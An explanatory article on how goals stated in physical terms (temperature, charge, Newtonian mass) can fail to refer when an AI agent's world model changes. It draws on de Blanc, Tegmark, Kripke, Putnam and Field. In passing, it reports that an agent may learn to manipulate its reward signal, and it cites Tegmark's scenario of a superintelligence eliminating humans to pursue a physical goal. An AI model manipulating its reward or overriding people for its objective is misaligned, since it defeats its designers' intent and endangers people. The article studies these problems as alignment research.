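# Reference Failure in Goals Stated in Physical Quantities

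## What it means for a goal to refer to a physical quantity

Each term in a goal, such as "this room", "temperature" or "forward velocity", should pick out something in the world, which philosophers call its referent. Reference failure is a fault in the statement of a goal in which a term picks out nothing, or has several candidate referents and nothing determines which one is meant. The fault is most surprising in goals that use the vocabulary of physics, because people expect to argue about what "happiness" or "fairness" means but not about what "20 °C" means.

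Engineers rely on that expectation when they give a thermostat a temperature to hold or train a simulated robot to walk by rewarding forward velocity. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Richard Sutton and David Silver, two prominent researchers on machines that learn by trial and error, want to extend the practice to agents that learn from measurable signals such as resting heart rate and carbon dioxide levels, rather than from human ratings alone. Such an agent's physical terms would need to refer to something definite, and to keep doing so when its sensors, surroundings or model of physics changed.

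### Quantities, values and measurements

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the official vocabulary of measurement science, uses the word "measurand" for the quantity that someone intends to measure. According to its entry for the term, specifying a measurand requires stating the kind of quantity and describing the state of whatever carries it. The entry's example is a steel rod, which expands with heat. A rod a metre long is roughly 35 micrometres longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C. If the measurand is the length at 20 °C, anyone who measures the rod at 23 °C has measured a different quantity and must correct the result.

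"Keep this region at 20 °C" therefore has several parts that need a referent: a kind of quantity, a region with edges, and a value. The word "quantity" obscures some of this because people use it both for length in general and for the length of one particular object, according to a draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to ballot in April 2026. In the draft, saying that object A has a mass of 0.1234 kg means that the mass of A and 0.1234 times the kilogram are the same mass. That statement doesn't mention an instrument. People use the reading on a display to try to find the value, and a designer who wants a certain temperature can often give the machine only the reading.

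### Utility, reward and the world model

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) sets out the standard definitions of what it means for a machine to have a goal. An agent's world model, which much of the alignment literature calls an ontology, consists of a set of possible hidden states, the probability of each observation in each state, and the probability of each next state after the agent acts. The agent receives only observations and has to infer the state from them. A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each trajectory $\tau$, a complete history of states, observations and actions. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$, its rule for acting, that maximizes the expected utility $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)]$, where $Q_\pi$ is the probability distribution over trajectories that the world model predicts under that policy.

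The expectation in $Q_\pi$ runs over futures in the model, and $u$ takes the model's states as its input, so a goal about temperature is connected to the actual room only through whatever in the model represents temperature. Levine describes a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The drone has a false belief about where the address is, but reference has not failed, because "the customer's address" still refers to a real doorstep. If reference had failed, there would be no fact for the belief to be false about.

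A reward function is different from a utility function, though people often confuse them. It is a rule, used in training, that gives a learning agent a number for each state or action, and training adjusts the agent to increase that number. Levine notes that a trained agent often does not adopt its reward as its own goal, especially where conditions in use differ from those in training. The reward is also usually a proxy, a computable quantity that the designer uses in place of the one she cares about. A physical term can therefore appear in the designer's instructions, in the code that computes the reward, and in whatever the trained agent ends up pursuing, and it can refer properly in one of these places and fail to refer in another.

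A thermostat has no model in which anything stands for temperature. Levine imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Each drop in temperature would then make the thermostat call for more cooling, and the room would get even colder. The people who built and installed the thermostat supplied whatever reference "20 °C" has.

### Tegmark's claim and de Blanc's counterexample

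Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made the boldest claim for physical vocabulary. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he asked whether an AI that keeps improving itself would keep the goal its makers gave it. He imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that souls do not exist. "Now what?" Tegmark asked. He used the example again in *Friendly AI* (2017), an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0*. The 2014 argument can be laid out in the following premises.

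1. An agent that becomes more intelligent will improve its world model, and some improvements will replace its picture of reality instead of adding detail to it.
2. A goal becomes undefined if its terms have no counterpart in the new model.
3. Words like "good", "meaningful" and "happy" are products of human evolution, so nothing guarantees that a better model will contain anything answering to them.
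4. Physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy and entropy, keep a rigorous definition however far the model improves.

He concluded that the only currently programmable goals "guaranteed to remain truly well-defined" as the AI gets more intelligent are those stated in physical quantities alone.

Premise 4 is the one in dispute from here on, and the one Tegmark supported least. He listed some quantities an AI might maximise, including the fraction of matter in the form of a given organism, the computational capacity of the Universe, and the amount of consciousness in it (on one theory of consciousness). He said only that these appear likely to be rigorously definable in terms of particle arrangements, but in the summary "likely" has become "guaranteed". A particle arrangement is itself a notion from present-day physics, and Tegmark set quantum effects aside when he used it.

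He did not advocate such goals. Maximising entropy ends in a uniform, unchanging universe. More generally, he argued, humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligent AI with a rigorous physical goal could better achieve it by eliminating them. He complained that nobody has found a final goal that is both definable and desirable. If premise 4 is false, the problem is worse, because the definable goals lose their guarantee as well.

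Three years earlier, de Blanc (2011) had published a counterexample in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which Tegmark did not cite. The paper describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of maintaining a particular temperature in a given region of space. The agent's utility depends on temperature, and therefore on the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them. The function that turned states into utilities then no longer has an input. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, and later work has kept the term. *Embedded Agency* (2019), for instance, uses it for cases where objects that people value turn out not to be part of better models of the world.

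De Blanc considered avoiding the problem by defining utility over the agent's own inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. He rejected this because a designer cares about changes in the environment, any reward signal is "only a proxy" for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. He preferred to translate the old utility function into the new model, and proposed a first method for doing so.

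De Blanc's case challenges premise 4, but he wrote only that it is "no longer obvious" how the agent should evaluate a state, which is weaker than saying that no answer exists. Human physicists went through the same change of theory and kept using thermometers. A defender of Tegmark can say that temperature was there all along and that the classical definition described it imperfectly. That may well be right, but the reply assumes that a term can keep referring to a quantity by some means other than the definition the programmer wrote down, and de Blanc's agent has only that definition.

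Temperature is not an unusual case. Armstrong's slides on what he calls model splintering, *"Generalised" models*, list successive models of a gas: the ideal gas laws, van der Waals's laws, bouncing atoms, and quantum models. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) chose diamond as a test goal because it seemed physically well defined, with the amount of diamond being the number of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification*, an article on the same problem, describes an agent with unlimited computing power that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest available hypothesis is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding its webcam, so it tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation.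 An agent whose goal has lost its referent may therefore keep acting vigorously on something its designer never thought of. According to the article, a real agent would probably meet the problem well before it discovered any new physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds internally.

### No referent, several candidates, or the wrong referent

The soul and the temperature in these stories illustrate one way a goal can fail, but other failures can look much the same from outside. A term in the goal may have no referent, or it may have several candidate referents and nothing to decide between them. Both are reference failures. If the term has a definite referent that the designer did not want, the goal is misspecified instead. We can usually tell the two kinds of failure apart by asking what the designer would say if she knew all the facts, including the physics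 and everything the agent did. She would say that her term did not settle the matter if reference failed, and that she named the wrong thing if the goal was misspecified. Three invented cases illustrate this test.

An engineer in 1880 builds a platform and instructs its controller to keep it at rest relative to the ether, the medium through which physicists then thought light waves travelled. The ether does not exist, so the term "ether" in his instruction has no referent, and no motion of the platform could satisfy or violate the instruction.

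A ferry company programs an autopilot to hold a speed of ten knots on a still lake, then moves the boat to a tidal river. On the lake, speed through the water and speed over the ground were always equal, so the company never had reason to choose between them. On the river they differ, because the surroundings have changed even though the physics has not. Against a current of four knots, a boat making ten knots through the water makes six over the ground. The company never specified which speed it meant, so this is also reference failure, with two candidates.

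A water authority tells a controller to maximise the volume of water behind a dam. The controller shuts the outlets, and the farms downstream dry up. The phrase "the volume of water behind the dam" has a clear referent, but the authority wanted irrigation and asked for storage, so this is a case of misspecification.

Each case needs a different remedy. The water authority already knows what it wants and has to replace one term with another. The ferry company has to decide something it had not decided before. The engineer in the ether case has to work out what the instruction was for, and may have to give it up. Sometimes the decision is not technical. *Ontology identification* asks whether diamond made of carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon with the same chemistry, should count for an agent whose original notion of carbon took no account of neutrons. It compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee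 is a person, where learning more about brains does not by itself determine how much to care about the chimpanzee.

The verdict also depends on which statement of the goal is being judged. If the ferry's software takes its speed from a paddle wheel under the hull, the term in the code definitely refers to speed through the water. If the company needs the boat to keep a timetable between two piers, the code refers to the wrong quantity, even though the company's written instruction was ambiguous. Hindsight can also distort the test. A ferry manager who has just missed the timetable may sincerely insist that she always meant speed over the ground, but her earlier plans and tests are better evidence than her recollection.

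### Vagueness and measurement error

Ordinary vagueness is a milder, related problem. "Keep the room warm" doesn't specify the exact temperature at which warmth begins, so it has many candidate meanings: at least 19.0 °C, at least 19.1 °C, and so on. These are close together, so a room that satisfies one nearly satisfies the rest. The ferry's two speeds, however, can differ by as much as the speed of the current. Where vagueness becomes reference failure depends partly on the agent, because an agent that pushes one candidate to an extreme can make it diverge from others it used to agree with.

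Measurement error is a different problem from reference failure. The JCGM defines *measurement error* as the measured value minus a reference value, which makes sense only if there is a quantity for the measurement to be wrong about. If a thermometer reads 20.4 °C in a region that is at 20.0 °C, the error is 0.4 °C, and the goal's terms still refer to a definite temperature. A better thermometer would fix this error, whereas the ferry company could not have settled which speed it meant by using a better speedometer.

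Metrologists use the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of measurement uncertainty that better instruments cannot remove. The online vocabulary of NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, defines it as the component of uncertainty "resulting from the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". If the definition of the steel rod's length doesn't state a temperature, even a perfect ruler leaves a range of lengths that fit it equally well. Metrologists usually add detail, such as a reference temperature of 20 °C, until the range is too small to matter for the purpose at hand. This works when the person writing the definition knows which details to add, but the designer of de Blanc's agent would have had to add a detail from a physics that the agent's first model did not contain.

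## How a physical term gets its referent

The designer of de Blanc's agent would not have needed to foresee quantum physics if "temperature" got its referent from something other than her written definition. Since about 1970, many philosophers of language have held that words for substances and natural phenomena do get their referents this way. Their best examples are gold, water and heat. The view is harder to apply to quantities such as charge, because nobody can point at a quantity on its own.

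### Definitions that come from a theory

Descriptivism is the view that a term refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. Devitt (1998), in *Reference*, gives the example of "Aristotle", which on this view refers to Aristotle because he was the last great philosopher of antiquity. In the same way, "electron" refers to whatever fits physicists' account of electrons. Hao (2026), in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, notes that early experimenters firmly believed an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times, a fixed mass and a fixed charge. Quantum mechanics contradicts the belief about position and momentum, and quantum field theory has made even the fixed mass and charge controversial. If all of those beliefs had to be true for "electron" to refer, the word referred to nothing when the electron's discoverers used it.

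Physicists replace their theories often enough to make this a general worry. Hilary Putnam put it as an induction in a passage that *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey, 1992) takes as its starting point. The argument is that no term from the science of more than about fifty years ago turned out to refer, so none of today's terms will either, except perhaps those for things we can observe. Putnam wanted a theory of reference that would block this argument. Descriptivism is vulnerable to it, and de Blanc's agent shows what reference failure would mean for a machine.

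Some descriptivists loosened the requirement, so that a name refers to whatever fits most of a cluster of descriptions. This allows for a few errors, but people can be wrong about nearly everything and still refer. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb has a false belief about Einstein rather than a true one about somebody else. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, thinks this argument from ignorance and error is about as close to a knock-down argument as philosophy gets.

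Descriptions also cannot give every term its referent. If "charge" gets its referent through "force", and "force" through "acceleration", some word must eventually connect to the world without the help of other words, or none of them refers to anything.

### Samples, effects and chains of speakers

*Naming and Necessity* (Kripke, 1980), a set of lectures given in 1970, describes how such a connection might arise. Someone first attaches a term to a thing by pointing at it or describing it, in what Kripke called an initial baptism. Other people learn the term from that person and pass it on to others. Each learner must intend to use the term for the same thing as the person she learned it from, but she needn't know much about the thing. A man who has heard Feynman's name in the market can refer to Feynman even if he couldn't tell him apart from Gell-Mann, another physicist. Philosophers call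 this the causal theory of reference, although Kripke thought it too sketchy to count as a theory.

A variable named "charge" in a controller's code intends nothing, so it can refer to charge only through the people who wrote and installed the code, as with the thermostat. (Whether the words of a language model refer is a separate dispute.)

Kripke extended the picture to substances. He imagined a baptism in which someone declares gold to be the substance that almost all the items in a sample are made of. Everything people use to recognise gold could then turn out to be false of it. If an optical illusion near the mines made a blue metal look yellow, people who discovered the illusion would conclude that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Iron pyrites looks like gold but isn't gold, because it is a different substance from the one in the sample. Chemists eventually found that having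 the atomic number 79 is what makes something gold.

According to Kripke, we identified heat and electricity by their effects, heat as whatever produces a certain sensation in us and electricity as whatever causes certain experimental results. These descriptions determine which phenomenon each word refers to, but they don't give the word's meaning. Heat would still exist in a world where nobody could feel it. Kripke called such a term a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. On his view, heat could not have been anything other than molecular motion, even though physicists needed experiments to discover that this is what it is.

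This is nearly what a defender of Tegmark needs. "Heat" referred to molecular motion even when people believed that heat was a fluid. But Kripke declined to discuss temperature, because "there is the question of how the actual scale is to be set", and he added in a footnote that the thermodynamic and statistical notions of temperature might differ. A thermostat's goal is a temperature, so the most famous example in this literature does not cover the quantity that matters here.

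Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, reached a similar view through a thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, which Putnam called XYZ. Nobody can distinguish it from water at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have found the difference, and a speaker on Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts as his double on Twin Earth. Putnam concluded that the Earth speaker's "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. When someone points to a glass and says "this is water", the word comes to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and finding out what that includes may take any amount of research. The speaker also presupposes that the glass holds the same stuff that people around her usually call water, and she doesn't intend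 her definition to stand if it holds gin.

If Putnam is right, a machine told by its designer in 1750 to keep a cistern full of water would violate the instruction by filling it with XYZ, even though neither of them could find that out. So under the causal theory, a goal can have a definite referent even when the agent has no way to distinguish it from a lookalike.

### Phlogiston and the qua problem

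Pointing at a charged metal ball doesn't single out its charge, because the ball also has a mass, a temperature and a volume. We could instead fix the term by an effect, as Kripke suggested for electricity, and say that charge is whatever causes this spark. But every effect has some cause, so a term introduced this way can hardly fail to refer.

The standard example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought combustible bodies contain and give off as they burn. No such substance exists. But if "phlogiston" meant whatever causes combustion, it referred to oxygen, and the chemists were right that phlogiston exists. Cummiskey raised this objection against Devitt, who had held that a theoretical term refers to the aspects of reality that prompted its use. In conversation, Devitt proposed changing "aspects" to "appropriate aspects". Cummiskey replied that the whole question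 is then what makes an aspect appropriate.

An over-generous theory of reference can give a term in a goal a referent that defeats the goal's purpose. A furnace owner in 1770 might tell a controller to remove the phlogiston from the air around his fire. According to the chemistry of his day, this should make the fire burn better, because air with less phlogiston in it can absorb more. If "phlogiston" refers to oxygen, the controller would follow the instruction by removing the oxygen, which would put the fire out. It seems much better to say that "phlogiston" in his instruction refers to nothing.

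Neither Kripke nor Putnam wanted every term to refer. Kripke described people who name a supposed new kind because they wrongly think some samples have a special characteristic, when the samples belong to a kind already known. He said that the new kind doesn't exist, but that if nobody had identified the older kind before, we might well have said that the new kind exists and that people were mistaken about the characteristic. On this account, whether a term refers can depend on the order in which people discovered things, and it would be odd for a machine's goal to depend on that.

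Putnam's answer, as Hao reconstructs it, was to give past scientists the benefit of the doubt. Niels Bohr's early description of the electron was false, but he was still referring to electrons because he would have accepted a reasonable correction to it, and later did. "Phlogiston" doesn't refer to oxygen, because only an unreasonable correction would make it do so. Hao finds this account right but incomplete, since Putnam gave no test for telling a reasonable correction from an unreasonable one.

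Fixing a term's referent with a sample raises a different problem, which philosophers call the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". In Devitt's example, someone introduces the word "horse" in front of a few horses. Those animals are also mammals, vertebrates and perhaps pets or investments. The speaker's causal contact with the animals doesn't determine whether the word applies to them as horses or as mammals.

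The problem also affects quantities that people identify by their effects. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, discusses Galileo's use of "heaviness" for whatever makes bodies near the Earth fall. The word could refer to a property of the falling body, a force between the body and the Earth, the curvature of space-time, or a collection of gravitons (the hypothetical particles of gravity). Each is a plausible cause of the fall at some level of detail, and pointing at a falling ball doesn't determine which one the word refers to. Similarly, it later turned out that Newton's "mass" could refer to either of two quantities.

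### Causal descriptivism

Robert Nola, Cummiskey and Stathis Psillos each responded by putting part of the description back. Their view is called causal descriptivism. Psillos (2012), in *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms*, defends a version that Hao states as follows, where $t$ is a term, $\phi$ the phenomena that prompted people to introduce it, and $D$ a description of how the referent brings those phenomena about:

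$$R(x) = x \text{ causes } \phi \text{ and } D(x)$$

$$t \text{ refers to } x \text{ if and only if } R(x)$$

For phlogiston, the phenomenon $\phi$ is combustion, and $D$ is the role the chemists gave to phlogiston: it is a component of the combustible body, and the body releases it in burning. The referent must both cause combustion and fit $D$. Oxygen plays a causal part in combustion, but it comes from the air and combines with the fuel, so it doesn't fit $D$. Nothing meets both conditions, so "phlogiston" has no referent. The causal condition ties the term to the world, but the term can still fail to refer because its referent must also fit $D$.

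The formula alone would allow a term to refer to two things at once if both satisfied $R$. Hao therefore requires the description to pick out only one kind, and a goal must meet the same condition to avoid the ferry company's problem.

(David Lewis, Frederick Kroon and Frank Jackson defended a different view under the same name, on which a speaker thinks of the referent as whatever stands in the right causal relation to her use of the word. Devitt objects that if the relation is there, it explains reference by itself and the speaker's thought about it is redundant. That objection doesn't touch Psillos, because his $D$ excludes candidates that the causal relation lets in.)

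Deciding how much to put into $D$ is hard. If $D$ contains everything the scientists believed, nothing will satisfy it after the next change of theory, which is the same problem descriptivism has. If it contains very little, oxygen satisfies it again, or several candidates do. Psillos thought scientists would get the amount about right, since they generally take care to associate enough with a term to identify its referent but not so much that the term couldn't survive a new theory. Hao doubts this. The early physicists attached definite position and momentum to the electron as firmly as anything else, and however careful they were, they couldn't have known to leave those out.

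Rivat thinks that Psillos's version still makes reference too easy in some cases. Psillos held that "luminiferous ether" referred to the classical electromagnetic field, which carries light at a finite speed as the ether was supposed to. To get this result, he had to drop the ether's mechanical nature from $D$. Even if "ether" did refer to the field, the 1880 engineer's instruction to keep his platform at rest relative to the ether would still have no content, because the field doesn't provide the standard of rest he was relying on.

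### Putting the experiment into the description

Hao proposes making $D$ exactly true by making it more specific. $D$ should state the causal properties by which the referent produces the phenomena, and give instructions for building and running the experimental setup in which the referent appears to have those properties. Scientists in the early 1900s knew how to build a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave visible tracks, even though they did not know where their theory of the electron would break down. A chamber built to their instructions still detects electrons.

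Inside such a chamber, electrons can have a definite position and momentum in the relevant sense. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle requires $\Delta x\,\Delta p \geq \hbar/2$, where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta p$ are the uncertainties in position and momentum and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, but the chamber's resolution is far too coarse for this limit to show. So "it has a definite position and momentum" is true of electrons in the chamber, according to Hao, although it is false of electrons in general.

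A theory that was entirely wrong provides the best case for the proposal. In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he judged five or six times better than common air for breathing and burning. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more. His theory was not accurate under any conditions, so restricting $D$ to the conditions in which a theory is accurate, as Rivat would, does not help here. But his recipe still produces oxygen. Hao concludes that Priestley was referring to oxygen when he talked about the gas in his jar. As Philip Kitcher had pointed out earlier, he was referring to nothing when he meant whatever fits the theoretical description. In an order to fill a chamber with dephlogisticated air, the term would therefore refer to oxygen if the order came with Priestley's recipe,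 and to nothing if it came with his theory.

On Hao's account, only the person who introduces a term needs to have $D$ in mind. The meaning of the term is just its referent, so later users can forget the original experiment. This explains how "beta particle" and "electron" could refer to the same thing before anyone knew it. It also explains how one word could have two referents. Wolfgang Pauli used "neutron" in 1930 for what we now call the neutrino, and James Chadwick used it in 1932 for the neutron. Anyone who took a goal about neutrons from the papers of those years would have to check whether the word came from Pauli or Chadwick.

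In practice, "exactly true" is a hard standard to meet. Hao cites J. J. Thomson, who in 1897 described the particles in cathode rays as negatively charged, with a mass-to-charge ratio about 1,400 times smaller than a hydrogen atom's. The modern figure is about 1,840. The gap is a measurement error rather than an effect too small for the apparatus to register, so describing the apparatus does not obviously make Thomson's number true. The natural fix is to add a tolerance to $D$, but then someone has to decide how large it should be.

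### McDowell's objection

All of these accounts rely on the idea that "the same liquid" or "the same kind" stands for one definite relation, which scientists can investigate. Kripke was entitled to this idea because he believed that kinds have essences. On his view, water is essentially H₂O, whatever anyone's interests are. Putnam came to reject such essences but kept his externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community. McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, argues that Putnam could not keep everything he wanted.

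McDowell first returns to Twin Earth, where a liquid called XYZ behaves exactly like water but has a different composition. For the later Putnam, composition matters to whether something is water only because it explains how water behaves. But modern chemistry ties behaviour to composition so closely that the existence of XYZ would show the chemistry was badly wrong. We would then lose our reason for caring about composition, and with it our only reason for denying that XYZ is water. McDowell suspects there might be no fact of the matter about what to call XYZ.

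His other argument draws on existing science, which classifies water differently for different purposes. In the Navier–Stokes theory of fluid flow, anything with the same values for viscosity and the other relevant quantities is the same fluid, so ice and steam are not the same as liquid water, though in elementary chemistry they are. In the Standard Model of particle physics, there seems to be no way to single out water at all. If what counts as the same substance depends on the theory, then pointing at a sample does not settle what "water" will refer to when the theory changes.

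Devitt disagrees about the science and thinks it supports Kripke's view of chemical kinds. If McDowell is right, externalism alone can't guarantee that "water" will keep its referent, though he hasn't shown that the referent ever changed. But Tegmark claimed such a guarantee for physical goals. A defender could limit the claim to fundamental physics and say that charge has an essence even if substances don't. McDowell considers a move of this kind and calls it a bet on future evidence. The bet looks better for charge than for water, since every successful theory of electricity since the eighteenth century has had a conserved quantity in the role of charge.

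### A clause for electric charge

Suppose an engineer wants a machine to keep the electric charge on a metal sphere at ten nanocoulombs. The sphere has a radius of nine centimetres, stands on an insulating support, and is wired to an electroscope, an instrument whose two thin gold leaves spread apart when the sphere is charged. Since 2019, metrologists have defined the coulomb by setting the charge of a proton at exactly $1.602176634 \times 10^{-19}$ coulombs. That settles the unit, but the engineer still has to write a clause that fixes what "electric charge" refers to.

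As a descriptivist in 1750, she might have followed Benjamin Franklin and defined electric charge as the amount of electric fluid that a body holds beyond its natural share. This clause fails because there is no such fluid. Today she would more likely use Coulomb's law and define charge as the quantity $q$ for which the force between two small bodies at rest is $kq_1q_2/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between them and $k$ is a constant. The law is very nearly true, but quantum effects slightly alter it at distances much smaller than an atom, so on a strict reading nothing satisfies this clause either.

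She can instead use a sample and write *electric charge is the quantity that this rubbed glass rod has*. This fails because the rod has many quantities and the definition doesn't single one out, which is the qua problem. Adding more rods would rule out some of these quantities, but every charged rod also has an electric potential, the quantity we measure in volts. To exclude potential, she would need a description of the respect in which the rods are alike.

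A clause might identify charge by its effect, as in *electric charge is whatever makes the leaves of this electroscope spread*. The candidates are the charge $Q$ and the potential $V$, which are related by $V = Q/C$. The capacitance $C$ depends on the size of the sphere and on what is near it. For this sphere on its own, it is about ten picofarads (ignoring the electroscope), so ten nanocoulombs give a potential of 1,000 volts. As long as nothing moves, it makes no difference which quantity the engineer meant. If somebody moves a grounded metal plate close enough to double the capacitance, the charge stays the same, but the potential falls to 500 volts and the leaves droop. A machine that keeps the leaves at their old angle will then double the charge on the sphere.

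A causal descriptivist would add a suitable $D$: *electric charge is the quantity that makes the leaves spread, that adds up when bodies touch, and that an insulated body keeps when its surroundings change*. Charge satisfies this description, but potential doesn't, because it fell when the plate came near. The clause would fail if the engineer added to $D$ that charge is a fluid, or if she left out the parts that exclude potential.

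Following Hao, the engineer would also describe the setup, including the dry air, the insulating support and the distance to the nearest other conductor, so that $D$ isn't false just because charge leaks away on a damp day. But this creates a problem for quantities that Hao's examples of particles and gases don't show. If the setup keeps every other conductor at a fixed distance, charge and potential stay proportional, and no observation made there can distinguish them. Specifying the circumstances more narrowly makes it easier for her description to be true, but harder for it to be true of only one quantity. She can solve this by including the movement of the plate in the setup, provided she already knows that moving a plate changes the ratio of charge to potential.

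## Newton's mass: one term, two candidate quantities

The engineer with the charged sphere could exclude electric potential from her clause because she knew that moving a metal plate can change one of charge and potential without changing the other. A physicist writing a goal about mass in 1850 knew of no similar distinction, because everything he could weigh or throw moved so slowly that the two quantities we now distinguish differed by too little for him to detect. Physicists learned to separate them only in the early twentieth century, and since the 1960s philosophers have argued about which, if either, Newton and his successors were referring to.

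### Proper mass and relativistic mass

A body's proper mass $m$, also known as its rest mass, is the mass that an observer moving along with it would measure. All observers agree on its value, however they move. Its relativistic mass $M$ is its total energy divided by $c^2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, and it depends on the body's speed $v$ relative to the observer:

$$M = \gamma m, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

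For a body at rest, $\gamma$ is 1 and the two masses are equal. At $0.6c$, $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 1.25$, so a body with a proper mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg.

Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass does not depend on how it moves. In special relativity, momentum is $\gamma m v$, where $m$ is proper mass and $\gamma m$ is relativistic mass. Relativistic mass times velocity therefore gives the momentum, but relativistic mass changes with the body's speed. Proper mass does not change with speed, but multiplying it by velocity does not give the momentum.

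### Field's argument

The philosopher Hartry Field built an argument on this mismatch in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Ryan's *Feyerabend and incommensurability* (2002) reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps.

1. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity. This is true of relativistic mass and false of proper mass.
2. He held that a body's mass is the same however it moves. This is true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass.
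3. So the two claims taken together are false, whichever quantity he meant.
4. Many of his other statements about mass are true whichever quantity he meant, so we should not conclude that his word referred to nothing.
5. Nothing gives us a basis for choosing one quantity over the other as what he meant.
6. Therefore there is no fact of the matter about which one he was referring to.

Field's examples for step 4 include a report that an object on a pan balance has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kg, and the claim that changing a body's velocity by a given amount takes more force if its mass is greater. Both were as true when Newton's contemporaries made them as they are now.

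The argument depends mostly on step 5. The causal theory of reference doesn't help a critic here, because any sample Newton might have pointed to had both a proper mass and a relativistic mass. Causal descriptivism needs a description that fits only one of these quantities, but a short Newtonian description fits both and a full one fits neither.

Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* suggests that usage among later Newtonians was no more decisive. It describes two ways students learn the word "mass". One student learns it through the second law of motion, as the ratio of force to acceleration, and then meets the law of gravity as a discovery about the world. Another learns it as the property that gravity acts on, and then meets the second law as the discovery. They agree about every body and every law until some observation conflicts with the theory. Then the first student is free to revise the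 law of gravity but not the second law, while the other is free to revise the second law but not the law of gravity. If Kuhn is right, people can share a word for centuries without agreeing on which law its referent must obey.

### Partial reference

Field concluded that Newton's "mass" partially denoted proper mass, partially denoted relativistic mass, and fully denoted neither. This differs from ambiguity, because every one of Newton's uses partially denoted both quantities. A modern physicist who means proper mass in one lecture and relativistic mass in the next is using an ambiguous word, but each use has a definite referent.

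A sentence containing such a word can still be true. Write $S[m]$ for the sentence with "mass" read as proper mass and $S[M]$ for the same sentence with "mass" read as relativistic mass. On Field's rule:

$$S \text{ is true if } S[m] \text{ and } S[M] \text{ are both true, and false if both are false.}$$

A sentence that is true on one reading of "mass" and false on the other is neither true nor false. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "a body's mass is the same however it moves" therefore both lack a truth value. Yet joining them with "and" makes a false sentence, because "mass" must mean the same thing in both halves, and on either reading one half is false.

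*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, a later paper by Field, gives an older example. Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, and they used "heavier than" almost entirely for things on the Earth's surface, where an object with more mass also weighs more. A 3 kg stone on the Moon has more mass than a 1 kg stone on the Earth but only about half the weight, and on Field's view there is no fact about which is heavier in the old sense. Newton in effect discovered that the old term had two candidate quantities, and Einstein discovered the same about Newton's "mass". Field expected that future physicists may find more such terms. He already suspected some in current gravitational theory, because physicists generally expect the fields they stand for to make no sense at very small scales.

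### A chamber kept at two kilograms

Suppose the physicist of 1850 writes the goal "keep the total mass in the chamber at 2 kg", and a machine still follows it in a laboratory that can accelerate bodies to $0.6c$. The chamber holds two bodies, each with a proper mass of 1 kg.

The word "total" introduces a further choice. Newton took the mass of a whole to be the sum of the masses of its parts, but proper masses don't add up in that way. A system with total energy $E$ and total momentum $P$ has a proper mass of its own:

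$$m_{\text{system}} = \sqrt{(E/c^2)^2 - (P/c)^2}$$

So the machine could add up the bodies' proper masses, add up their relativistic masses, or calculate the proper mass of the whole system. The table below shows the results in kilograms, as measured by someone at rest in the chamber, and the verdict under Field's rule when all three readings count as candidates.

| State of the chamber | Sum of proper masses | Total relativistic mass | Proper mass of the whole | Is the goal met? |
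|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bodies at rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| One at rest, one moving at $0.6c$ | 2 | 2.25 | 2.12 | No verdict |
| Approaching head-on at $0.6c$ each | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | No verdict |
| After colliding head-on and sticking together | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | No |

In the head-on case the momenta cancel, so the proper mass of the whole is just the total energy divided by $c^2$. If the bodies stick together and nothing escapes, all of that energy ends up in one stationary body, which therefore has a proper mass of 2.5 kg. The extra half kilogram was energy of motion and is now mostly heat. (It amounts to about $4.5 \times 10^{16}$ joules, or ten megatons of TNT, so nobody should build this chamber.)

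If the machine adds up proper masses, its goal is met while the bodies fly towards each other, but it must stop them from colliding because the collision would raise the total from 2 kg to 2.5 kg. If it adds up relativistic masses, the goal already fails while the bodies are in flight, and the collision doesn't change the total. The machine would then slow the bodies down or remove some material. Field's rule determines when the goal is met, but in the "no verdict" rows a machine also needs a rule for how to act when the candidates disagree.

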